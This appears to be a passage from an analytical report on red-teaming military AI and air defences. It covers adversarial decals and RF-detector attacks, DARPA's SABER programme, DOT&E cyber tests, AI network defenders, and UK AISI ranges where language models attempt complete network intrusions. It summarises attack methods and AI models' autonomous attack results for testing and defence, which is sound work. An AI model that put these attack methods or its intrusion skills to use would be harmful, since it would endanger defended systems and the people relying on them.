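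An attack is harder when one pattern has to work on many views. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) attacked an image model in simulation on 24 overhead views of vehicles. Patterns fitted to each image succeeded on all 24, while a single printable pattern for every vehicle and altitude succeeded on 42 per cent. Published pictures of a model missing an entire vehicle may show a pattern fitted to that one image, so a reader needs to know whether the pattern had to work on others.

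### Three trials outside the computer

Three recent studies tested such attacks in the physical world. Two concern aircraft observing vehicles from above, which is the reverse of air defence. The closest equivalents in a defensive system are the camera on an interceptor drone and the ground camera that confirms a radar track, so applying the results to either is an inference. The third study tested attacks on radio receivers that detect drones, a function that fielded counter-drone systems also perform.

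Shrestha and colleagues designed a roof decal that could be printed and carried on a real vehicle. They had full access to two models and tested the decal on these and others, under 13 conditions in all. For every result, they also measured the effect of an ordinary object of the same size as a control. The decal made object detectors, which draw a box around each vehicle, lose between 2.9 and 6.8 per cent of vehicles, but the control accounted for between half and nine tenths of that loss. The optimised pattern itself never added more than 2.6 percentage points. It had a much larger effect on some segmentation models, which label every pixel, adding nearly 60 points in the worst case.

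The camera's height and angle limited the attack more than changes in light did. Against one segmentation model to which the attackers had full access, the decal succeeded on 69 per cent of vehicles seen from 19 to 30 metres up, but on under 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres. It succeeded on 29 per cent of vehicles seen from within 10 degrees of directly overhead and on none beyond 60 degrees.

In the study's small physical test, the team put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that imitated flight. None of the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of altitudes showed a successful attack. With a true success rate of p, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)²¹, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 13.3 per cent. The result therefore rules out rates above 13.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but does not exclude the 12.1 per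 cent that the simulation predicted. The bound may be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts as one trial, the bound rises to about 35 per cent. The one successful physical attack was at a closer range than the simulated altitudes.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports a stronger effect on real cars. Woo and Lee had full access to YOLOv3, an older detector, and printed patterns for three cars. The footage has 5,225 frames from about 40 metres, the height of a ten-storey building, and 2,126 frames from a drone at about 60 metres. The detector's average confidence score for the car fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal level. Woo and Lee credit the table of field results to an earlier work, so the flights may be older than the paper.

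The best placement of the pattern also differed between simulation and outdoor tests. In edited images, strips on the ground around the car reduced confidence by 86 per cent and a patch on the roof by 73 per cent. Outdoors, the roof patch usually did better, probably because it moved with the car, while small placement errors made the strips less effective. A red team that tested only the top-ranked attack from simulation outdoors would usually have chosen the weaker one.

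The field measure compares cars with and without a pattern but doesn't test a random pattern, so it cannot separate the effect of optimising the pattern from the effect of having any pattern at all. In edited images, a random roof patch already cut the detector's accuracy score from 56 to 20, while the optimised patch cut it to 6. A fall in confidence also causes a missed car only if it crosses the system's detection threshold. A detection whose confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.3 is discarded at a threshold of 0.4 but kept at 0.25.

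*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial closest to air defence. The detectors turn radio signals into images of frequency against time and search them for particular drones' transmissions. The team recorded four types of drone, trained five detectors and computed an additional signal meant to hide one type while leaving the others visible. The study is unusually informative because it tested attackers with different levels of access. The figures below are for one type of drone and give the detectors' average precision, a score on which 1 is perfect.

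| What the attacker had | Average precision across the five detectors |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Random noise only | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| The detector itself | 0.00 to 0.08 |
| A detector of the same design, trained on other recordings | 0.35 to 0.62 |
| Substitutes for all five designs, trained on other recordings | 0.23 to 0.54 |
| Substitutes for the other four designs only | 0.33 to 0.64 |

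The attack was weaker without access to the model, but it still worked. However, the substitute detectors were trained on recordings that the same team had made with the same equipment, and a real enemy's recordings would probably be less similar to the defender's. The attack's effect also varied by drone type, and for another type, two of the five detectors kept an average precision of 0.90 or more.

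Gazit and colleagues then transmitted the signal over the air, using the version prepared on substitutes for all five designs. Without the attack, the detectors missed between 0.2 and 9.6 per cent of the target drone's signals, and with it they missed between 71.5 and 100 per cent. The trial took place in an office, with the drones switched on but not flying, each on a fixed channel and 3, 5 or 7 metres from the antenna. It did not include the changes in signal strength and reflections that would occur with a drone flying several hundred metres away. The study shows that the attack can work over the air, but does not estimate how well it would work at an operational range.

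An attack on a radio detector or a camera leaves the defence's other sensors untouched, and how much they help depends on how the software combines them. Suppose an attack makes a camera miss half its targets while a radar still misses 10 per cent, and the misses are independent. If either sensor can raise the alarm, the pair misses 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent. If the software avoids false alarms by requiring both sensors to agree, the pair misses 1 − 0.5 × 0.9, or 55 per cent, which is more than the camera would miss alone.

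### From missed frames to missed attacks

The studies measure errors per image or per signal, but a commander cares whether an attacking weapon gets through. The software that processes the model's outputs can tolerate many errors or very few, depending on how they are distributed.

Take a tracker that opens a track when a detector reports an object in at least three of five successive frames. The detector misses 10 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of a track is the sum of the chances of three, four and five hits:

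10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590 = 0.991.

The track forms 99.1 per cent of the time, so the detector's errors rarely prevent a track from forming. If an attack raises the misses from 10 to 50 per cent, three or more hits become exactly as likely as two or fewer, and the track forms 50 per cent of the time. A fivefold rise in missed frames therefore raises missed tracks more than fiftyfold, from 0.9 to 50 per cent.

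If the miss rate is the original 10 per cent but all the misses fall together, the detector detects an object in either all five frames or none, and the track forms 90 per cent of the time. The detector's score is still 90 per cent, but the defence fails to open a track about twelve times as often. An attack can therefore do damage by making errors persist across frames, even if it doesn't raise the average error rate.

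A defence usually gets more than one chance to detect a target. Suppose each group of five frames is an independent trial, the target stays in view for four groups, and an attack cuts the chance of forming a track in each group to 50 per cent. The probability that no track forms is then 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent, and the probability that one forms late is about 44 per cent. The delay may not matter against a slow drone at long range, but it may be fatal if the interceptor needs the lost seconds. If the misses persist because the target itself confuses the detector, waiting for more frames doesn't help.

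The same distinction applies across a raid. Suppose 20 identical drones arrive, and the detector misses an average of 10 per cent of them for the whole time they are in view. If the misses are independent, about two drones get through untracked in a typical raid. If all 20 share the feature that confuses the detector, the defence may track every drone in nine raids out of ten and none in the other. The average is still two per raid, but an enemy who can choose the feature can get all 20 through untracked whenever he wants.

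Red teams therefore need to record the sequence of hits and misses along each approach, not only the totals, and should then run the sequences through the real tracking software. The lowest miss rate that Gazit and colleagues measured under attack was 71.5 per cent. At that rate, a tracker with this rule would have a 14 per cent chance of opening a track if the misses were independent, but the published totals don't show whether they were.

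### Whether laboratory attacks survive in the field

Some specialists think these attacks pose little danger outside the laboratory. In work summarised by Shrestha and colleagues, Hartnett and colleagues printed patterns to fool overhead detectors and concluded that the real-world threat may be lower than earlier research suggested. The National Academies committee reached a similar view in 2023 about attacks that need free access to a model. Shrestha and colleagues' own results also suggest that the threat is limited, since altitude and angle quickly weaken the attack.

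DARPA's public page for its *SABER* programme describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown" because nobody has practically demonstrated attacks on it in operational settings. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that researchers mostly worked in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. Laboratory results could therefore overstate or understate the threat in the field. An attack is easier in a laboratory because the printed pattern stays clean and the camera stays close. But a laboratory team usually tries one method at a time, whereas an enemy can combine a printed pattern with jamming and a stolen copy of the software.

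The field evidence is mixed. Shrestha and colleagues mention an earlier trial by Du and colleagues in which patterns on and around real cars worked against an overhead detector, and Woo and Lee report the same. A null result on two model cars cannot overturn those findings. However, the successful attacks were against one older detector from 40 or 60 metres, which does not show that a modern defence would fail at a kilometre.

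The disagreement is partly about what success rate would matter. Suppose a pattern removes 12 per cent of the detections that a camera would otherwise make. If the missed detections are spread randomly across frames, the tracker described above still opens a track about 94 per cent of the time, and a sceptic can reasonably call the attack a nuisance. If the 12 per cent are instead particular objects that the camera misses in every frame, an enemy can test patterns on a similar model and use only the ones that work. Few published studies report enough to tell which case applies.

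The other part of the sceptics' argument is about access. Keeping enemies away from the model helps, because in the radio trial the attacks prepared on the detector itself were by far the strongest. But attacks prepared on substitute models also did serious damage, and an enemy can build a substitute without stealing anything. The sceptics have the stronger case on printed patterns at long range. They have much less support on radio detectors, where the first over-the-air test succeeded against every detector tested, although only across a room.

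### DARPA's SABER programme

SABER is meant to replace this argument with measurements. It aims to build an AI red team that can serve as a model for others and assess battlefield systems in the settings where soldiers will use them. Bastian hypothesizes that a team equipped with physical, cyber and electronic-warfare methods, as well as attacks on the AI itself, will assess such systems more effectively than a team without them. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he says earlier work has been "overly focused on the model" and has neglected sensors, data links and the rest of the pipeline.

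The programme plans two exercises. In the first, an autonomous ground vehicle must cross difficult terrain while the red team tries to reduce its average speed by corrupting its perception. Its sensors may include cameras, thermal sensors, satellite navigation, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar. In the second, a drone with rotors, an optical camera and perhaps a thermal camera must complete a reconnaissance or strike mission under electronic attack, while the red team tries to make the mission fail.

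Each exercise is due to last nine months, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. The first experiment mainly sets a baseline, and the red team then has time to improve its methods before the next. This repetition is the most valuable part of the design because it can show how quickly an opponent learns, whereas a single test only shows how a system performs against one set of attacks.

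DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists four levels of access at which the red team will work: white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box. White-box means full knowledge of the model, gray-box means partial knowledge, and black-box means access to inputs and outputs only. Hidden-box appears to mean that the team lacks even that access. If DARPA runs the same attacks at each level, it can measure how much protection secrecy provides, which would help settle the argument about access.

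The agency also intends to test poisoned data pipelines, vary how conspicuous the attacks are, and make the red team deal with several sensors at once. The models are small classifiers and detectors, not language models. The red team may break into a network or use jamming to reach the AI, but damage to ordinary software alone does not count.

DARPA scores the red team with

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C),

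where P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each scaled to a common range, and the weights θ add up to one. A vehicle slowed from 10 to 6 kilometres an hour gives P = 0.6. The programme wants R to rise 20 per cent above the baseline by the third experiment and 40 per cent by the fourth.

The formula rewards attacks for being cheap and fast as well as damaging. That suits a measure of the red team, but it makes R harder to interpret as a measure of the vehicle's weakness. With equal weights and T and C both at 0.5, P = 0.6 gives R = 1.88. If T and C fall to 0.27 and P stays the same, R rises by 40 per cent although the vehicle is no slower than before. Anyone who uses SABER's results to judge a system will need P on its own, at each level of access.

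No results from the exercises appear to be public as of October 2026. DARPA planned to start in November 2025 with four months of preparation, so the first exercise would have run from about March to December 2026. In the latest public news, the software company Kitware (2026) announced in May that it had a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The timing suggests that the schedule may have slipped. Publication may be slow in any case, because DARPA must approve it and participants need a security clearance.

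SABER's relevance to air defence is inferred, since neither vehicle defends anything against air attack. The drone in the second exercise partly resembles an interceptor drone that steers by camera, and methods for corrupting sensor data or training sets could apply to both. But an air-defence radar has to detect small, fast objects against the sky, and its operators may have seconds to act, so the effect of a patch that slows a truck is weak evidence about that task. The red-team organisation and the graded access would transfer more easily than the scores. DARPA names DOT&E among the bodies it expects to take up the work.

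### Defences and attackers who know about them

SABER will share its findings with the vehicles' developers, but DARPA has excluded developing defences from the programme's scope. None of the three physical trials tested a defence. Many defences have been proposed, and they fail in different ways once the attacker knows about them.

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to the training data so that the model learns to handle them. The National Academies committee warned in 2023 that defences built this way work against known attacks but not novel ones, and that greater robustness often lowers ordinary performance. It also warned that too much adversarial training could let an enemy with limited access discover which attacks the developers had prepared for.

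Patch detection searches an image for suspicious areas and masks or repaints them. Some versions look for the sharp, busy texture that attack patterns often have. An attacker who knows this can settle for a smoother one. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that printable decals may be harder to find because they already lose fine detail, but they present this as an untested hypothesis. Woo and Lee cite a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, which found that how accurately a defence locates a patch may not reliably indicate whether it restores the detection.

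Consistency checks compare successive frames or different sensors. Woo and Lee propose them for aerial video, because a pattern that hides a car in one frame may fail to hide it in the next. With these checks in place, an attacker must keep the effect steady across frames or fool two sensors at once, which is harder. The checks are weakest against persistent errors, which produce the same wrong answer in every frame.

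Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee that no change within an image region of a stated size can alter the classifier's answer. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole method, which makes this the only approach here that doesn't depend on guessing the attacker's next move. Certified defences have usually reduced accuracy and speed, although the committee pointed to work by Salman and colleagues that made both losses smaller. The guarantee does not cover a pattern larger than the stated region, and a certificate for images does not cover false radio signals.

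In a fair test of any of these defences, the red team knows the design and can prepare new attacks against the model and defence together. Suppose a filter lowers the detector's hit rate from 90 to 85 per cent in normal use but raises it from 50 to 80 per cent against an old attack. With independent misses and the three-in-five rule, the chance of a track falls from 99 to 97 per cent in normal use and rises from 50 to 94 per cent under attack. But if an attacker who has studied the filter can push the hit rate down to 55 per cent, the chance of a track drops to 59 per cent and most of the benefit is lost.

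A failed attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Shrestha and colleagues at first found one image model almost immune, with an attack success rate of 0.5 per cent, and the model's design offered a plausible explanation. They then found a fault in their search for an attack pattern, and fixing it raised the rate to 5.9 per cent. Testers should therefore confirm that the same attack method succeeds on a comparable undefended model before they credit a defence with stopping it. They also need a plain object of the same size as a control. Otherwise, they may credit the defence with removing an effect that the attack pattern never caused.

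To limit what an enemy can learn, the committee suggested "battle reserve" models, which a force would keep out of use until war so that the enemy could not probe them beforehand. How much this would help depends on how different the reserve model is from the models already in use. In the radio trial, attacks that the team had prepared without any detector of the target's design still cut average precision from above 0.9 to between 0.33 and 0.64. A reserve model trained on the same recordings as its predecessor may share many of its weaknesses. A red team can check this in peacetime by testing the reserve model against the attacks that beat the old one.

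## Cyber red teams against air defences and AI network defenders

An enemy who breaks into the network around a machine-learning component can delay the radar data it receives, change its output on the way to the operator, or shut down the computer it runs on, so he may not need to fool the component itself. US testers look for such weaknesses with a standard two-stage method, which they use on radars and command software with or without machine learning.

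### Cooperative and adversarial assessments

The first stage, a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, is done openly with the system owner's help. Under procedures in a DOT&E memorandum (2014), the team reads documents, inspects equipment, interviews staff, runs automated scanners and tests passwords. It tries to find every significant weakness and judge the risk that someone could exploit it. In the second stage, an adversarial assessment, a red team attacks the system while operators use it to carry out their mission.

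The memorandum also allows findings from the cooperative stage to replace the red team's own reconnaissance where necessary. A state might spend a year mapping a network before it attacks, whereas a red team may have only a few weeks. The findings give the team some of the knowledge that such an attacker would have gathered.

The number of flaws a red team finds is a poor measure of how well a defence would survive an attack. Suppose a team finds 200 flaws in an air-defence command post, of which 199 affect office computers and one lets an intruder delay radar tracks by 15 seconds. Fixing the 199 would reduce the count by 99.5 per cent but leave the air defence as exposed as before. The count also rises with the time the team spends looking, so a thorough test can make a system look worse than a careless one.

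Testers need to know how a flaw affects the mission, which also depends on the engagement. If operators take 20 seconds to decide and the interceptor must launch within 30 seconds of the first track, an intrusion that adds a 15-second delay loses the engagement, but one that adds 8 seconds does not. Besides threats that get through and wasted interceptors, testers should record how long operators take to notice the intrusion and recover from it.

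The list of flaws is still useful to engineers because an adversarial assessment normally tries only a few routes into the system. If the red team fails, the mission was safe from that team during that test, but an enemy could still exploit a weakness the team had no time to use.

Cyber weaknesses often determine how DOT&E rates a system's survivability, which is its ability to keep performing its mission under attack. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E assessed the survivability of 12 military systems. It found six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. The sample is small and covers systems of all kinds, so it doesn't give a failure rate for air defences.

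### Missile-defence tests in fiscal year 2025

The US missile-defence network had three cyber tests in fiscal year 2025, according to DOT&E. The tests covered three kinds of radar and C2BMC, the command software that passes tracks between radars and weapons and directs some of the radars.

| Date | What testers assessed | Cooperative stage | Adversarial stage | DOT&E observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
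| October 2024 | Long Range Discrimination Radar and C2BMC, set up for homeland defence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| July 2025 | AN/TPY-2 transportable radar, on an operational set | Yes | Yes | No |
| July 2025 | Early warning radar at RAF Fylingdales in Britain | Yes | No | No |

The Fylingdales team considered threats from insiders, who have authorised access, and "nearsiders", a term that usually means people who can get physically close to the equipment but have no account on it. This was sensible because an attacker may be unable to reach the radar over the internet. The test had no adversarial stage, so it could identify weaknesses but not show what an attack would do to the mission. DOT&E gives no public results for any of the three tests, and its list for the year contains no cyber test of an interceptor system.

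DOT&E's wider and more serious finding is that the network has an extensive attack surface (all the points where an intruder could enter or interfere) and that nobody has rigorously tested the whole network in operationally realistic settings. Testing each part separately cannot fill this gap. A radar may be working even though its tracks arrive late, as may the interceptor battery waiting for them. Both would pass their own tests, but together they would let the missile through.

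DOT&E wants to measure the full effect of a cyber attack through tests that combine several parts of the network, military operators, and linked simulations with accredited performance. Simulated missiles can keep the operators busy while the red team interferes with the software they are using.

The Missile Defense Agency has planned such tests but has struggled to carry them out at their intended scope. DOT&E attributes this to delays in other tests, unavailable equipment, and parts of the network that the agency later judged untestable in their current configuration. AN/TPY-2 radars and the THAAD interceptor system helped defend Israel that year, though DOT&E does not say whether this disrupted any cyber test. The untestable parts of the network are the most worrying problem if they are configured the same way in service, because an enemy can still attack them.

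DOT&E recommends that the agency finish cyber testing before giving new versions to military users, and regularly assess several parts together. It had made both recommendations the year before. In the meantime, DOT&E wants testers to combine the results from individual parts. This would make better use of existing data, but it could not reveal a failure that occurs only when the parts exchange information.

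Access is a problem in other programmes too. DOT&E lists networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testers among the year's common test limitations. In February 2025, a team assessed an Air Force operations centre, a type of headquarters whose duties include air defence. The site had newer software and hardware, but the team could not collect usable data on them because of operational constraints, system administration decisions and inadequate support from the programme office. The same thing had happened at another test the year before.

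### The shortage of red teams

Even with full access, the Pentagon would not have enough people to do the work. In fiscal year 2022, DOT&E reported that persistent shortages of staff and resources limited the red teams that play state adversaries. Three years later, as demand for adversarial testing grew, it was still asking for more trained testers, assessment teams and red teams. It also planned to study how recent cuts had affected the testing workforce.

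The gap is wider for AI. DOT&E warned in its *Cyber Assessments* for fiscal year 2020 that AI would soon require entirely new assessment tools and increase the shortage of expertise. By fiscal year 2023, DOT&E and its partners were speeding up work on such tools. In its fiscal year 2025 report, DOT&E still listed AI-based attack and defence among the subjects in which test teams needed more expertise, alongside cloud systems, unusual network protocols and systems that exchange data by radio.

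The Army's experience was similar. AFCEA's *Army Cyber Researchers Develop AI Red Teaming Capabilities* quotes Bastian, then at the Army Cyber Institute, as saying that the office that usually supplies the Army's red teams had never worked "from a counter-AI perspective". He thought the necessary capabilities might take another couple of years to develop. He wanted training for test engineers and easy-to-use tools, because the exercises and playbooks for ordinary software did not cover a command system that used AI.

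DOT&E has tried to make better use of its existing teams. In fiscal year 2025, its Cyber Assessment Program carried out 16 assessments of mission effects during exercises and 12 cooperative events. It also ran six long campaigns in which red teams kept their access to networks and used a foothold in one region to target activity in another. These campaigns imitate a patient enemy better than short tests do, and one team can support several commands at once.

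But commanders also need exercises to train their staff, so they have a reason to limit what a red team may disrupt. DOT&E is working to get commanders to approve a wider range of cyber effects. Until it succeeds, a mission may survive an exercise partly because of the limits on the red team.

### Measuring an AI network defender

A learned network defender may only raise alarms, or it may also isolate machines and block accounts without waiting for an analyst. The Army Cyber Institute has studied both. Bastian told AFCEA that his colleagues were using reinforcement learning to develop "dynamic playbooks", sets of responses that change with the situation. They also had a range called CyberVAN, where they could build networks of different sizes, from a tactical unit's to a large organisation's.

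CyberVAN combines simulation with emulation. A simulated computer may be little more than a list of properties, such as whether an intruder controls it, so a defender can practise against millions of attacks quickly. An emulated computer runs real software, which is slower but shows whether an attack or a response works as the simulation predicts. Another tool links CyberVAN to a model of ground combat. In principle, a similar link to an air-defence model could show whether blocking an account causes the defence to miss an interception.

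Militaries have published much less about their results than this research effort suggests. DOT&E reports an event in October 2024 at a naval research centre in Crane, Indiana, where its cyber assessors joined the armed services and academic researchers to pair attacking and defending AI tools. It does not give the size of the network, the kind of attacker, the number of false alarms or how much service the defenders interrupted. The event shows that the Pentagon has begun to test such tools against each other, but not how well any of them works.

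DOT&E reports some progress in exercises with human defenders. Navy ships with an embedded cyber-defence team reported more incidents when red teams attacked them. In the exercise Global Thunder 2025, US Strategic Command became measurably better at combining data from sensors on several networks. Neither result shows how much AI contributed. The rise in reported incidents is also hard to interpret without a count of false reports, because a crew that reported everything would also score well.

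The share of a detector's alarms that are false depends heavily on the mix of traffic in the test. A detector might catch 95 per cent of malicious events and wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. On a range where half the events are malicious, 99.9 per cent of its alarms would be correct. A working network might produce a million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. There, the detector would raise about 95 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in eleven would be correct. This difference shows why DOT&E wants ranges that generate neutral as well as malicious traffic.

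When an automated defender can act on its alarms, any false alarm may interrupt a service. A fair test therefore has to count the outages the defender causes as well as those the attacker causes. Suppose an attack would stop radar tracks for 60 minutes in a day. The defender reduces that to 10 minutes, but also isolates healthy servers, which stops the tracks for another 30. Testers who count only the attacker's damage will report an 83 per cent improvement, although the total loss has fallen from 60 minutes to 40, an improvement of 33 per cent.

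On a day without an attack, the same defender costs 30 minutes and gains nothing. If q is the probability of an attack on a given day, the expected loss in minutes is

60q without the defender, and 30 + 10q with it.

Leaving the defender on would reduce the expected loss only if attacks came on more than six days in ten (q > 0.6). An air-defence commander might reasonably switch it on during a crisis and limit it to advising analysts at other times. Testers can supply the figures for this choice only if they include runs with no attacker.

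An enemy may also try to provoke the AI defender into harming the network it protects. If the defender isolates a radar that sends suspicious traffic, an attacker needs only to imitate that traffic during a raid to cut the radar off from the network. The red team should know how the defender responds and try to turn those responses against the mission. It also needs to test the defender's machine learning, because an attacker could evade its classifier or poison the traffic records it learns from.

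A defender trained against one scripted attacker may learn only that script. It could block the usual next step every time but fail as soon as an intruder takes another route. As with target drones, developers should keep some attackers out of training and use them only in the test, and at least one should be free to change its method after a failure.

In August 2024, the Pentagon's chief information officer issued a policy that requires military organisations to plan operational tests of the cybersecurity products they buy. This would presumably cover network defenders built with machine learning. The usefulness of these tests will depend on how good the attackers are, and the strength of automated attackers has changed quickly.

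### AI models as attackers

The clearest public measurements come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It built two simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where general-purpose language models try to carry out a complete attack without human help. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and requires 32 steps. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* explains.

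In an earlier round of tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. With a budget of 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes), each model completed about 22 steps on average. Their performance was still improving as the budget grew. Testers therefore need to report an AI attacker's token budget as well as which model it used.

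In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI now reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

These samples are small, so six successes in ten are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six of the nine by chance about 18 per cent of the time. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because earlier models could not complete that kind of network.

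Neither range had active defenders. AISI said in April that the ranges also lacked defensive software and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The networks were small, and the model was given access before each attack began. In July, AISI still described its ranges as lacking defenders, although it had announced plans to build defended ones.

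The missing alarms could make a large difference. Suppose a defender has a 5 per cent chance of noticing each of the 32 steps, independently of the others. An attacker who makes no mistakes then has a 19 per cent chance (0.95³²) of completing them all unnoticed. If the defender has a 10 per cent chance at each step, the attacker's chance falls to 3 per cent. A model that tries many things noisily may do well on a range without defenders but be caught early on a guarded network. However, AISI did not reward stealth, so its results don't show how quiet the models could be.

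The head start matters as much for air defence. Getting into an isolated radar network may be the hardest part of the attack, and it usually requires an insider, a compromised supplier or someone near the equipment. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E sent teams to test physical security at nine sites, and they found weaknesses at several facilities that then allowed cyber access. An enemy who gets that far might use an AI model to carry out the rest of the attack.

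The ranges do show that skills once confined to trained teams are becoming easier to obtain. AISI found in July that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were closer to the leading models than in 2025, when they lagged by 6 to 10 months. That comparison covers progress up to February 2026, and AISI does not claim that open models will match the later gains made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But testers can no longer assume that criminal groups lack the skill for a long attack on a poorly defended network.

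AI attackers could also ease the shortage of red teams by handling routine attacks, leaving people free to look for less obvious ones. They would make network defenders easier to test too, since testers could replace last year's script with a stronger attacker as soon as one is available. The defender would then need to be retested, because an 80 per cent success rate against a weak attacker is little evidence of how it would perform against a strong one.

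### What repetition can and cannot prove

Testers can attack a copied network, restore it and attack it again thousands of times. They can change one setting and keep everything else the same, or repeat the test after a software update. They can also use the same programs as real intruders, whereas missile testers usually have to use surrogates. A missile test uses up a target and often an interceptor, and the weather and the crew will be different next time.

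Repeating attacks lets testers detect much rarer failures. If a missile defence stops all 20 targets in its tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The limit falls to 0.1 per cent for a network defender that stops all of 3,000 independent attacks, but no missile-defence programme could afford that many flights.

The second figure is valid only if the attacks are independent. Suppose testers run 600 attacks on each of five network configurations, and the configuration alone determines whether an attack works. Their 3,000 results then amount to five observations, and the upper limit on the failure rate across configurations is 45 per cent, not 0.1 per cent. More runs on the same five configurations would not lower it. Testers would learn more from different networks and attackers.

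Real tools also have a drawback, because they represent attacks that are already known, while a state may be saving an unknown weakness for a war. Once engineers repair a flaw, tools that relied on it stop working, so a test full of old tools may mostly measure how well the owner installs updates. A missile can also become outdated, but the defender cannot make it harmless with a patch.

Human operators cannot repeat a test thousands of times. After a few attacks, they learn what the red team does, and their later responses no longer show how they would react to a surprise. High-volume testing therefore best suits the automated parts of a defence, with a smaller number of adversarial assessments to examine how operators respond.

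Air-defence testers could repeatedly attack copies of the command software while the originals stayed in service, as DOT&E suggests for US cyber forces' systems. These tests could show how often an attack delays or corrupts a track, but testers would still need a credible missile simulation to learn how many of those errors let a warhead through. DOT&E also wants simulations of long-range engagements to include cyber effects.

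Even tests that are easy to repeat may not be repeated. DOT&E had too little data to judge whether US Cyber Command's own collection of systems for cyber operations could continue its mission under cyber attack. It said that the command still needed to establish a regular test programme and invest in the infrastructure to run it.

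## The operators as part of the system under test

An attacker can beat an air defence through its crew without breaking into the network or fooling the classifier. In many systems a person must approve each shot or can at least stop it. If that person decides wrongly or too late, a working radar and a good interceptor do not help.

Jammers and decoys can fill the screen with false tracks that take attention away from the real ones. Attacking in large numbers has a similar effect. An operator with 60 seconds to deal with three tracks has 20 seconds for each, but only two seconds each for 30 tracks, so the attacker has cut the decision time per track tenfold without building a faster missile. An attacker can also make it hard to tell friend from foe, for example by sending drones along the route that friendly aircraft use to come home. Weapons that fly low and appear late leave the crew little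 time to check anything.

The software's advice should help most under this pressure, but operators can rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to ignore a correct recommendation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By its account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

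A red team can exploit both errors. One convincing machine mistake at the right moment may be enough to trigger automation bias, while repeated false alarms can lead a crew to ignore the system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew that has seen only correct advice in exercises may therefore be the easiest to fool.

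### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. One of the aircraft was a British Tornado jet, lost on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry into that loss, and is the more detailed of the public accounts of the two incidents.

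The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer compared tracks with stored criteria, and the Tornado's descent matched those for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them.

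The battery then tried identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft's equipment replies. The Tornado did not reply to the encrypted code. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, and that the aircrew did not know about it. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

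The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training had focused more on generic threats than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men on board.

On 2 April, Patriot fire killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 who was returning to his carrier. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated launch procedures. The public summary of the investigation did not explain the misidentification. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, the military took more than 20 months to release the findings.

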